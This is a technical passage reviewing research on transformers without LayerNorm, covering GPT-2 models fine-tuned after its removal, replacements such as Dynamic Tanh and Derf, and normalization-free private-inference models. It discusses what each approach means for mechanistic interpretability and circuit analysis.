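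| Model | Entropy (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 (printed as 0.0019) |
| Medium, LN-free | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| XL, control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| XL, LN-free | 2.381 | 0.025 |

An entropy of 2.86 nats corresponds to choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens, and 2.53 nats corresponds to about 13.

The preprint gives the calibration error of the original GPT-2 Medium as 0.0019, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. An estimate can't lie so far outside its own interval, so the printed figure almost certainly has an extra zero. The figure for GPT-2 XL also makes 0.019 much more likely. With that correction, removing LayerNorm made the error about 1.8 times as large, rather than the 18 times implied by the printed figure.

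The changes in GPT-2 XL are much smaller. Its LN-free version is slightly more confident than the original but less confident than the control, so fine-tuning explains the whole drop in entropy. Its calibration got worse by 0.003, while the control's stayed the same. The LN-free XL is therefore a little overconfident because its predictions are worse, not because it became more certain than other fine-tuned models. The comparison for Medium has no control, so we can't tell how much of its larger drop in entropy came from fine-tuning.

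Baroni and colleagues concluded that the overconfidence must have more complicated causes than the loss of the confidence neurons. When they disabled the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the LN-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

The match in entropy deserves more weight than this conclusion gives it, because it suggests that losing these neurons could explain how confident the LN-free Small is. It doesn't explain why the model predicts worse, because 0.06 nats is nearly the whole gap between the two models on the filtered Pile. Both confidence and accuracy matter, since a model that is equally confident but less often right is more overconfident. Still, a matching average doesn't prove that the two models are confident in the same places.

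Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP layers in an LN-free model must handle inputs that vary more in size, which may make them worse at expressing uncertainty. Another possible cause is logit chasing, Kanavalau and colleagues' term for the growth in logits they observed without a final normalization.

They didn't test this explanation on the LN-free GPT-2 models. One objection is that longer vectors also increase the loss from confident mistakes. On text that the model hasn't memorized, lengthening all the vectors stops reducing the loss once confidence matches accuracy on average. Logit chasing could therefore be a better explanation for overconfidence on text unlike the fine-tuning data than for overconfidence in general.

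Dividing all of a model's logits by one well-chosen constant would help separate these explanations. If this removed the calibration error, the logits were too large overall. If much of the error remained, the model would be worse at telling easy predictions from hard ones, which is closer to what we would expect from losing neurons that respond to context. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause of the overconfidence as a question for future work.

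### Whether an LN-free model can stand in for the original

The abstract of *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* expresses the hope that LN-free models will make interpretability research more precise. Researchers can study an LN-free model for its own sake, as a capable language model with fewer nonlinear steps, or use it to learn about the original GPT-2. Whether it works like the original matters a great deal for the second use but not for the first. Baroni and colleagues regard the internals of the two models as similar but not identical.

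The best evidence that the three models are similar is the patching experiment, where their results looked much the same block by block. This suggests that information about the names travels through the same positions at about the same depth. But patches to the whole residual stream can't show which heads move the information. Two models could use different heads to pass a name to the last position in the same block.

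The same confidence neurons appear in every version, but this is weaker evidence. They have the same weights in the LN-free model largely because fine-tuning did not change them, and they no longer have any effect there. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had survived.

The change in attention sinks is a more direct reason for caution in circuit analysis. The share of heads that attend strongly to the first token fell by ten percentage points, so at least about 38 heads in GPT-2 Medium now distribute their attention differently. The number could be higher, because some heads may have changed in the opposite direction. Many of these heads may be unimportant, but a head that was inactive on some text in the original model might now be adding something to the residual stream.

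A stricter test would use a well-understood circuit, such as the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. This circuit includes the name mover heads and the backup heads that replace them. One could check whether the same heads have the same roles in the LN-free model, and whether ablating them does as much damage. The control should get the same checks, since fine-tuning alone might change some of these roles. The backup heads would be particularly interesting because self-repair in the original model can also come from the final LayerNorm.

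Another test could use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split a model's activations, approximately, into features that are easier to interpret. If an autoencoder trained on the original GPT-2 also reconstructed the LN-free model's activations well, and its features became active on the same text, the two models would probably represent much the same things. The first position would need separate treatment, because the original model's vector there is several times longer. Baroni and colleagues mention circuits built from such features only as an idea for later research. Kanavalau and colleagues evaluated the LN-free models in 2026, but they did so to compare the models' losses with those of models from the gradual method, which gives little information about internal mechanisms.

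The safest way to use an LN-free model is to look for a mechanism there and then test it in the original model with ablations and patches. Direct effects are exact in the LN-free model, which makes the search easier, and the test doesn't depend on the two models being alike. However, a search in the LN-free model won't find mechanisms that need a variable scale, such as the confidence neurons.

A different training target may also keep an LN-free model closer to the original. Another reader of Heimersheim's post suggested fine-tuning the model to reproduce GPT-2's full probability distribution over the next token, instead of training it only to predict the token that actually follows. This would penalize overconfidence directly, because a model that gave its top token 90% where GPT-2 gave it 70% would have a higher loss even when that token was right. The model could still compute those probabilities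 differently from GPT-2, so the tests on known circuits would still be necessary.

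## Models trained without normalization from the start

The LN-free versions of GPT-2 had LayerNorm for nearly all of their training, so their circuits formed while LayerNorm rescaled every vector. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning then adapted those circuits to fixed scales. A model that never had normalization needs no such fine-tuning before an analyst can multiply its weights together, but it is difficult to train.

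### Small models built for analysis

Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel (2024) is a four-layer, 44-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. It has no LayerNorm, and its MLP layers use ReLU. Its PyPI page describes it as a model for mechanistic interpretability. It comes with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs and with transcoders, which are trained to approximate the MLP layers using more interpretable features.

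Without LayerNorm, the direct connection between two transcoder features is a single fixed number. Suppose feature i in an early layer writes the vector dᵢ when it is active, and feature j in a later layer reads the stream through the vector eⱼ. If feature i has activation aᵢ, it adds

aᵢ·(eⱼ·dᵢ)

to the input of feature j, whatever else is in the stream. With aᵢ = 2 and eⱼ·dᵢ = 0.6, this is 1.2 in every text. In a model with LayerNorm, it would be 0.6 where the LN scale is 2 and 0.4 where it is 3. (Feature i can also affect feature j through the layers in between, which the formula leaves out.) The one-layer model of Turner, Wu and Batson gets the same benefit from having no normalization. TinyModel's page reports no comparison with a version that has LayerNorm, so a circuit found in TinyModel may be specific to models without it.

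The best-known analysis of a model without LayerNorm is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Its main model has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. It learns to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm but kept the MLP, the reverse of what Elhage and colleagues had done.

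They found that the logit of each candidate answer c is roughly a sum of cosines:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k·cos(w_k·(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113

The sum runs over five values of k that the model learned in training. For 60 + 70 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. For any other answer, at least some of the cosines are lower.

Because there is no nonlinearity between the neurons and the logits, the researchers could multiply the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix and treat the product as one fixed matrix that maps 512 neurons to 113 answers. That matrix consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine of c for each of the five frequencies, so the neurons only have to provide the matching sines and cosines of a + b.

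A final LayerNorm wouldn't spoil this, since it would divide all 113 logits by the same number, but an earlier LayerNorm might. To get from functions of a and b to functions of a + b, the network has to multiply terms such as cos(w·a) and cos(w·b). If a head writes p + q in some direction, the square of the LN scale includes (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q², which contains the product pq. A model with LayerNorm could therefore do part of the multiplication in the normalization step. This isn't far-fetched, as Baroni and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Winsor that LayerNorm can compute complicated functions in toy models. The evidence for the trigonometric account is strong for the model that Nanda and colleagues trained, but applying the account to transformers with LayerNorm would require repeating the analysis on them.

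Baroni and colleagues expect training without any normalization to work only for small models. Larger ones have needed something in its place.

### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The gain γ and bias β are the same as in LayerNorm, and α is one learned number per layer. Tanh acts on each entry of the vector separately. It is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it squashes extreme values.

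The idea came from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against their outputs, mostly in image and speech models. For any one token, the points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of that token's entries by the same number. Tokens with larger entries are divided by a larger number, so their lines are flatter, and all the lines together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly linear middle of the curve.

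Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens each, with RMSNorm and with DyT. The training loss was 1.59 with RMSNorm and 1.60 with DyT at 7 billion parameters, and 1.53 and 1.54 at 13 billion. At 34 and 70 billion, the losses were the same to two decimal places. Average scores on 15 language tasks were also the same. This is good evidence that large language models can train without per-token statistics, but for DyT the researchers also added a learned scaling factor after the embeddings and tuned the starting value of α for each model size in separate runs of 30 billion tokens.

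### Why DyT is less useful for reading weights

In trained image models, α ended up close to one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. Since tanh(αx) is roughly αx for small inputs, DyT mostly acts like the fixed scale in an LN-free model. It differs for large entries, where it creates problems for an analyst that LayerNorm doesn't.

Apart from its centring and gain, LayerNorm changes a vector's length but not its direction. DyT changes both. With α = 0.5, it maps the vector (1, 4) to about (0.46, 0.96), so the second entry goes from four times the first to about twice the first. A component's contribution also depends on what other components have written to the same entry. A head that writes 1 to an entry adds 0.46 to the output if the entry is otherwise 0, but only 0.02 if it already holds 4.

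DyT is harder to freeze than LayerNorm. An analyst can freeze a LayerNorm with one number per position, but a frozen DyT would need a separate slope for every entry, or 4,096 per position in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. DyT also gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a special role. In the 2021 models, rotating the stream and the matrices around it leaves the output unchanged (once the gains are folded in), but with a tanh on each coordinate, the same rotation changes the output. Baroni and colleagues object that DyT is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

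DyT does make it easier to calculate the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) needed the Jacobian to train sparse autoencoders whose features have few connections across an MLP layer. Every output of LayerNorm depends on every input through the mean and the scale, so for a stream of 64 numbers the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that can be nonzero. For DyT it has 64, one per coordinate, so the researchers could include the normalization step in an efficient formula. These entries still change with the input. The model has only 216,000 parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it to swap LayerNorm for DyT instead of training it with DyT throughout.

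*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) includes a small experiment that compares a nonlinear substitute for normalization with no normalization. Somani designed the substitute, BandNorm, so that automatic solvers could analyze it. It centres the vector and keeps the totals of its positive and negative entries within bounds, which makes it piecewise linear. He used it in a model of about 8,000 parameters that picks the right closing quote or bracket, then used a solver to try to prove that small changes to the final residual stream never change the answer. One retrained model had no problem with its answers, but the proof failed at all four sizes of change he tested because half of the inputs lay too close to a boundary between two linear pieces.

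A retrained model without normalization passed at all four sizes, and the reason is simple. If the right token leads another by m in the logits, and u and v are the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix, then changing every entry of the stream by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most

ε·Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

With a lead of 0.6 and a sum of 20, the answer doesn't change for any ε below 0.03. Proving this takes one subtraction and one sum per competing token, without a search over cases.

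### Why a linear map fails early in training

Training with αx in place of tanh(αx) would avoid these problems, but training diverged when Zhu and colleagues tried this in two vision transformers. The smaller model reached 58.5% accuracy and the larger 61.0% before diverging. With tanh, the same models reached 80.3% and 82.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for the point at which training breaks down, using the larger of these two architectures:

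- A plain linear function failed, but the same function cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2%, almost the 82.3% of LayerNorm.
- A mixture of 90% tanh and 10% linear reached 82.3%. An equal mixture failed.
- Functions without an upper limit worked if they grew slowly, like a logarithm. Those that grew as fast as x to the power of two thirds failed.

They attribute the failures to very large gradients at the start of training. This fits the results on late removal, where a trained GPT-2 can adapt to a linear map that a vision transformer can't be trained with from the start, provided the change isn't abrupt. Kanavalau and colleagues, who removed normalization during training, kept it fully active for only the first 5% of steps in their small models, then gradually faded it out until it was gone near the end of training. Full normalization may be essential for only a short time and merely useful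 afterwards. However, their models had at most 30 million parameters, and the failures of the linear map come from image classifiers, so neither result establishes an exact threshold for language models.

The linear map also failed under a training recipe designed for LayerNorm. Zhu and colleagues tested two older methods, Fixup and SkipInit, that choose the starting weights so that activations stay small. Both avoided divergence with lower learning rates, but reached only 77.2% and 74.1% accuracy in the larger vision transformer. A third method, σReparam, limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It reached 82.5%, compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm.

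This third method deserves more attention from interpretability researchers than it seems to get. It constrains the weights, which are fixed after training, so the finished model has neither a variable scale nor a tanh in place of LayerNorm. An analyst could therefore multiply the weights on either side of that point directly. If the method also worked in a language model of useful size, researchers would have what late removal provides in a model that was never trained with LayerNorm.

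### Later results and larger gaps

Chen and colleagues later compared many S-shaped functions and chose Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where s is a learned shift and erf is a similar curve from statistics. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Derf matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, while DyT reached 2.97. Derf's loss on the training data was 0.022 nats higher than LayerNorm's. The researchers think that such functions generalize better because they can't adapt to each token. For an analyst, Derf has the same drawbacks as DyT.

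Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, reports much worse results for DyT. With 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text, DyT raised the validation loss of a 64-million-parameter model from 3.63 to 4.31. It was worse than LayerNorm at all five model sizes, and the gap was largest (27.9%) for the biggest model, which had 3.78 billion parameters. With only 1 million tokens, DyT greatly helped the smallest model, because the LayerNorm version memorized its training data.

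These results conflict less with the LLaMA runs than they seem to. Verma's main runs lasted 5,000 steps, about 160 million tokens for the smallest model, and Zhu and colleagues trained on more than 1,000 times as many. Verma also found that a larger α reduced the gap, so careful tuning might have narrowed it. However, two of six DyT runs with a Llama-style design failed to train. Verma traced this to the gated MLP, which multiplies two signals together and can push the tanh far into its flat part.

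Verma also measured how often DyT is far from linear. With 118 million tokens, 23% of its inputs had |αx| > 2, where the slope is less than a tenth of its value at zero. Replacing DyT with a straight line would badly misrepresent those inputs.

The table compares the loss of each model with that of a similar model with ordinary normalization:

| Source | Normalization | Parameters | Difference in loss |
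|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DyT from the start | 70 billion | 0.00 nats (training loss) |
| Verma | DyT from the start | 3.78 billion | +27.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Derf from the start | 124 million | 0.00 nats |
| Somani | BandNorm from the start | GPT-2 Small size | +0.184 nats |
| Somani | LayerNorm removed after training | GPT-2 Small size | +0.009 nats |
| Kanavalau and colleagues | Faded out during training | 30 million | +0.010 nats |

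Somani's two results are the closest to a direct comparison of early and late removal, and late removal degraded performance about a twentieth as much. The comparison isn't clean, because BandNorm may simply be a poor substitute and the late removal included 5,000 extra training steps. The second model also had altered attention and MLP layers, so its baseline is the same altered model with LayerNorm. Only the two models in the last two rows are linear where LayerNorm would be, and both began training with normalization rather than a substitute.

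### Removing both kinds of nonlinearity for private inference

Research on private inference also removes LayerNorm and activation functions, but mainly to reduce computation time and communication. In private inference, a user sends encrypted text to a company's model, which computes its answer without decrypting the text. Additions and multiplications are fairly fast under encryption, but square roots, divisions and comparisons need slow protocols that exchange a lot of data. LayerNorm and activation functions rely on these slower operations, so they take up much of the time and communication. Removing them provides evidence from outside circuit analysis about which parts a transformer can do without.

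In *ReLU's Revival*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models without LayerNorm, partly because LayerNorm makes mechanistic interpretability harder. They found that the choice of activation function began to matter in these models. ReLU gave a perplexity 8.2% lower than GeLU (about 0.09 nats of loss), although GeLU is usually the better choice in ordinary transformers.

They explain this through the entropy of the attention weights. If a head gives weights a₁, a₂ and so on to the tokens it can attend to, its entropy is

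H = −Σ aⱼ·ln aⱼ

A head that attends to one token has an attention entropy of 0, and one that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens has an entropy of ln 128, or about 4.9. Without LayerNorm, the models with GeLU had many heads in early layers whose entropy stayed close to the maximum, which Jha and Reagen call entropic overload. These heads roughly average the tokens, which is also the behaviour behind rank collapse. ReLU reduced the problem. When Jha and Reagen let the model learn the activation function's slope for negative inputs, the slope moved towards zero, its value in ReLU.

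*AERO* (Jha and Reagen, 2024) also removed the activation functions. Each MLP then consists of two consecutive matrices, which can be merged into one. If the residual stream has d dimensions and the MLP has 4d neurons, merging reduces the MLP's weights from 8d² to d². The attention softmax is the only nonlinear step left inside the network.

Training such a model is unstable. Entropy tends towards zero in the deeper heads, while in early heads it is still too high. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen added a penalty on heads whose entropy is too far from a threshold learned separately for each head. In a follow-up, *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025), they also stabilized the merged MLPs by constraining their weights or by scaling their outputs by learned factors. With all of these fixes, each merged MLP is still a fixed linear map once training ends. The σReparam method also aims to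 prevent attention entropy from collapsing, which suggests that the size of the weights and the sharpness of attention are closely linked without LayerNorm between them.

These models come closest to having both simplifications at once. The merged MLPs remain, but they are linear maps applied at each position, which path expansion can handle. With the attention patterns held fixed, the logits are exactly linear in the tokens, with no LN scales to freeze. In the 2021 models, that was true only if one ignored LayerNorm. The softmax-only models predict text less well than ordinary ones of similar design, and Jha and Reagen were measuring encryption overhead, not tracing circuits. The entropy penalty is also a drawback for circuit research because it directly influences how widely heads spread their attention, so a head that looks diffuse may be diffuse because of the penalty.

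### Whether the two routes lead to the same mechanisms

After LayerNorm was removed from the trained GPT-2 Medium, the model lost the oversized vector at the first position but kept most of its attention sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar result in a LLaMA model of about 1 billion parameters trained with DyT instead of normalization. Its largest activations were smaller than with normalization, and attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. The agreement is encouraging because the two models differ in design and in whether they were first trained with normalization. Attention sinks are probably useful in themselves, and the oversized vector is probably just one way to produce them when LayerNorm is present.

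Other mechanisms probably differ between models trained without LayerNorm and models that had it removed. The confidence neurons in the LN-free GPT-2 models still have large weights but no longer do anything. Training would not have favored such neurons in a model that never had a variable scale. If that model also has fewer ways to express uncertainty, it may have developed another during training, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily produce. The private-inference results also suggest that heads in early layers develop differently without LayerNorm, at least with GeLU, whereas GPT-2's heads had already formed when its scales were fixed.

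Induction heads are more likely to be shared by models trained without normalization and models that had LayerNorm removed after training, because the basic circuit doesn't depend on the LayerNorm scale. The two kinds of model probably have similar circuits for moving information between positions and different ones for controlling vector size and prediction confidence, but this is a guess from indirect evidence.

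A controlled test would need a set of models with the same architecture, starting weights and training data. One would keep LayerNorm, one would have it removed at the end of training, and one would train without it from the start, or from as early as training allows. Researchers could then run the same tests on all of them, such as looking for induction heads on repeated random tokens and for neurons that write to directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. They would need to repeat this with several random seeds, because even two ordinary models can differ in which heads do what.

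Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models on TinyStories, with six seeds per size, both with normalization throughout and with normalization gradually removed during training. The largest models took about 15 hours each on one GPU. They compared losses, logit sizes and gradients. It would take modest extra work to extend this experiment by adding one version that loses normalization only at the end of training and another that loses it as early as possible, then examining the attention heads.
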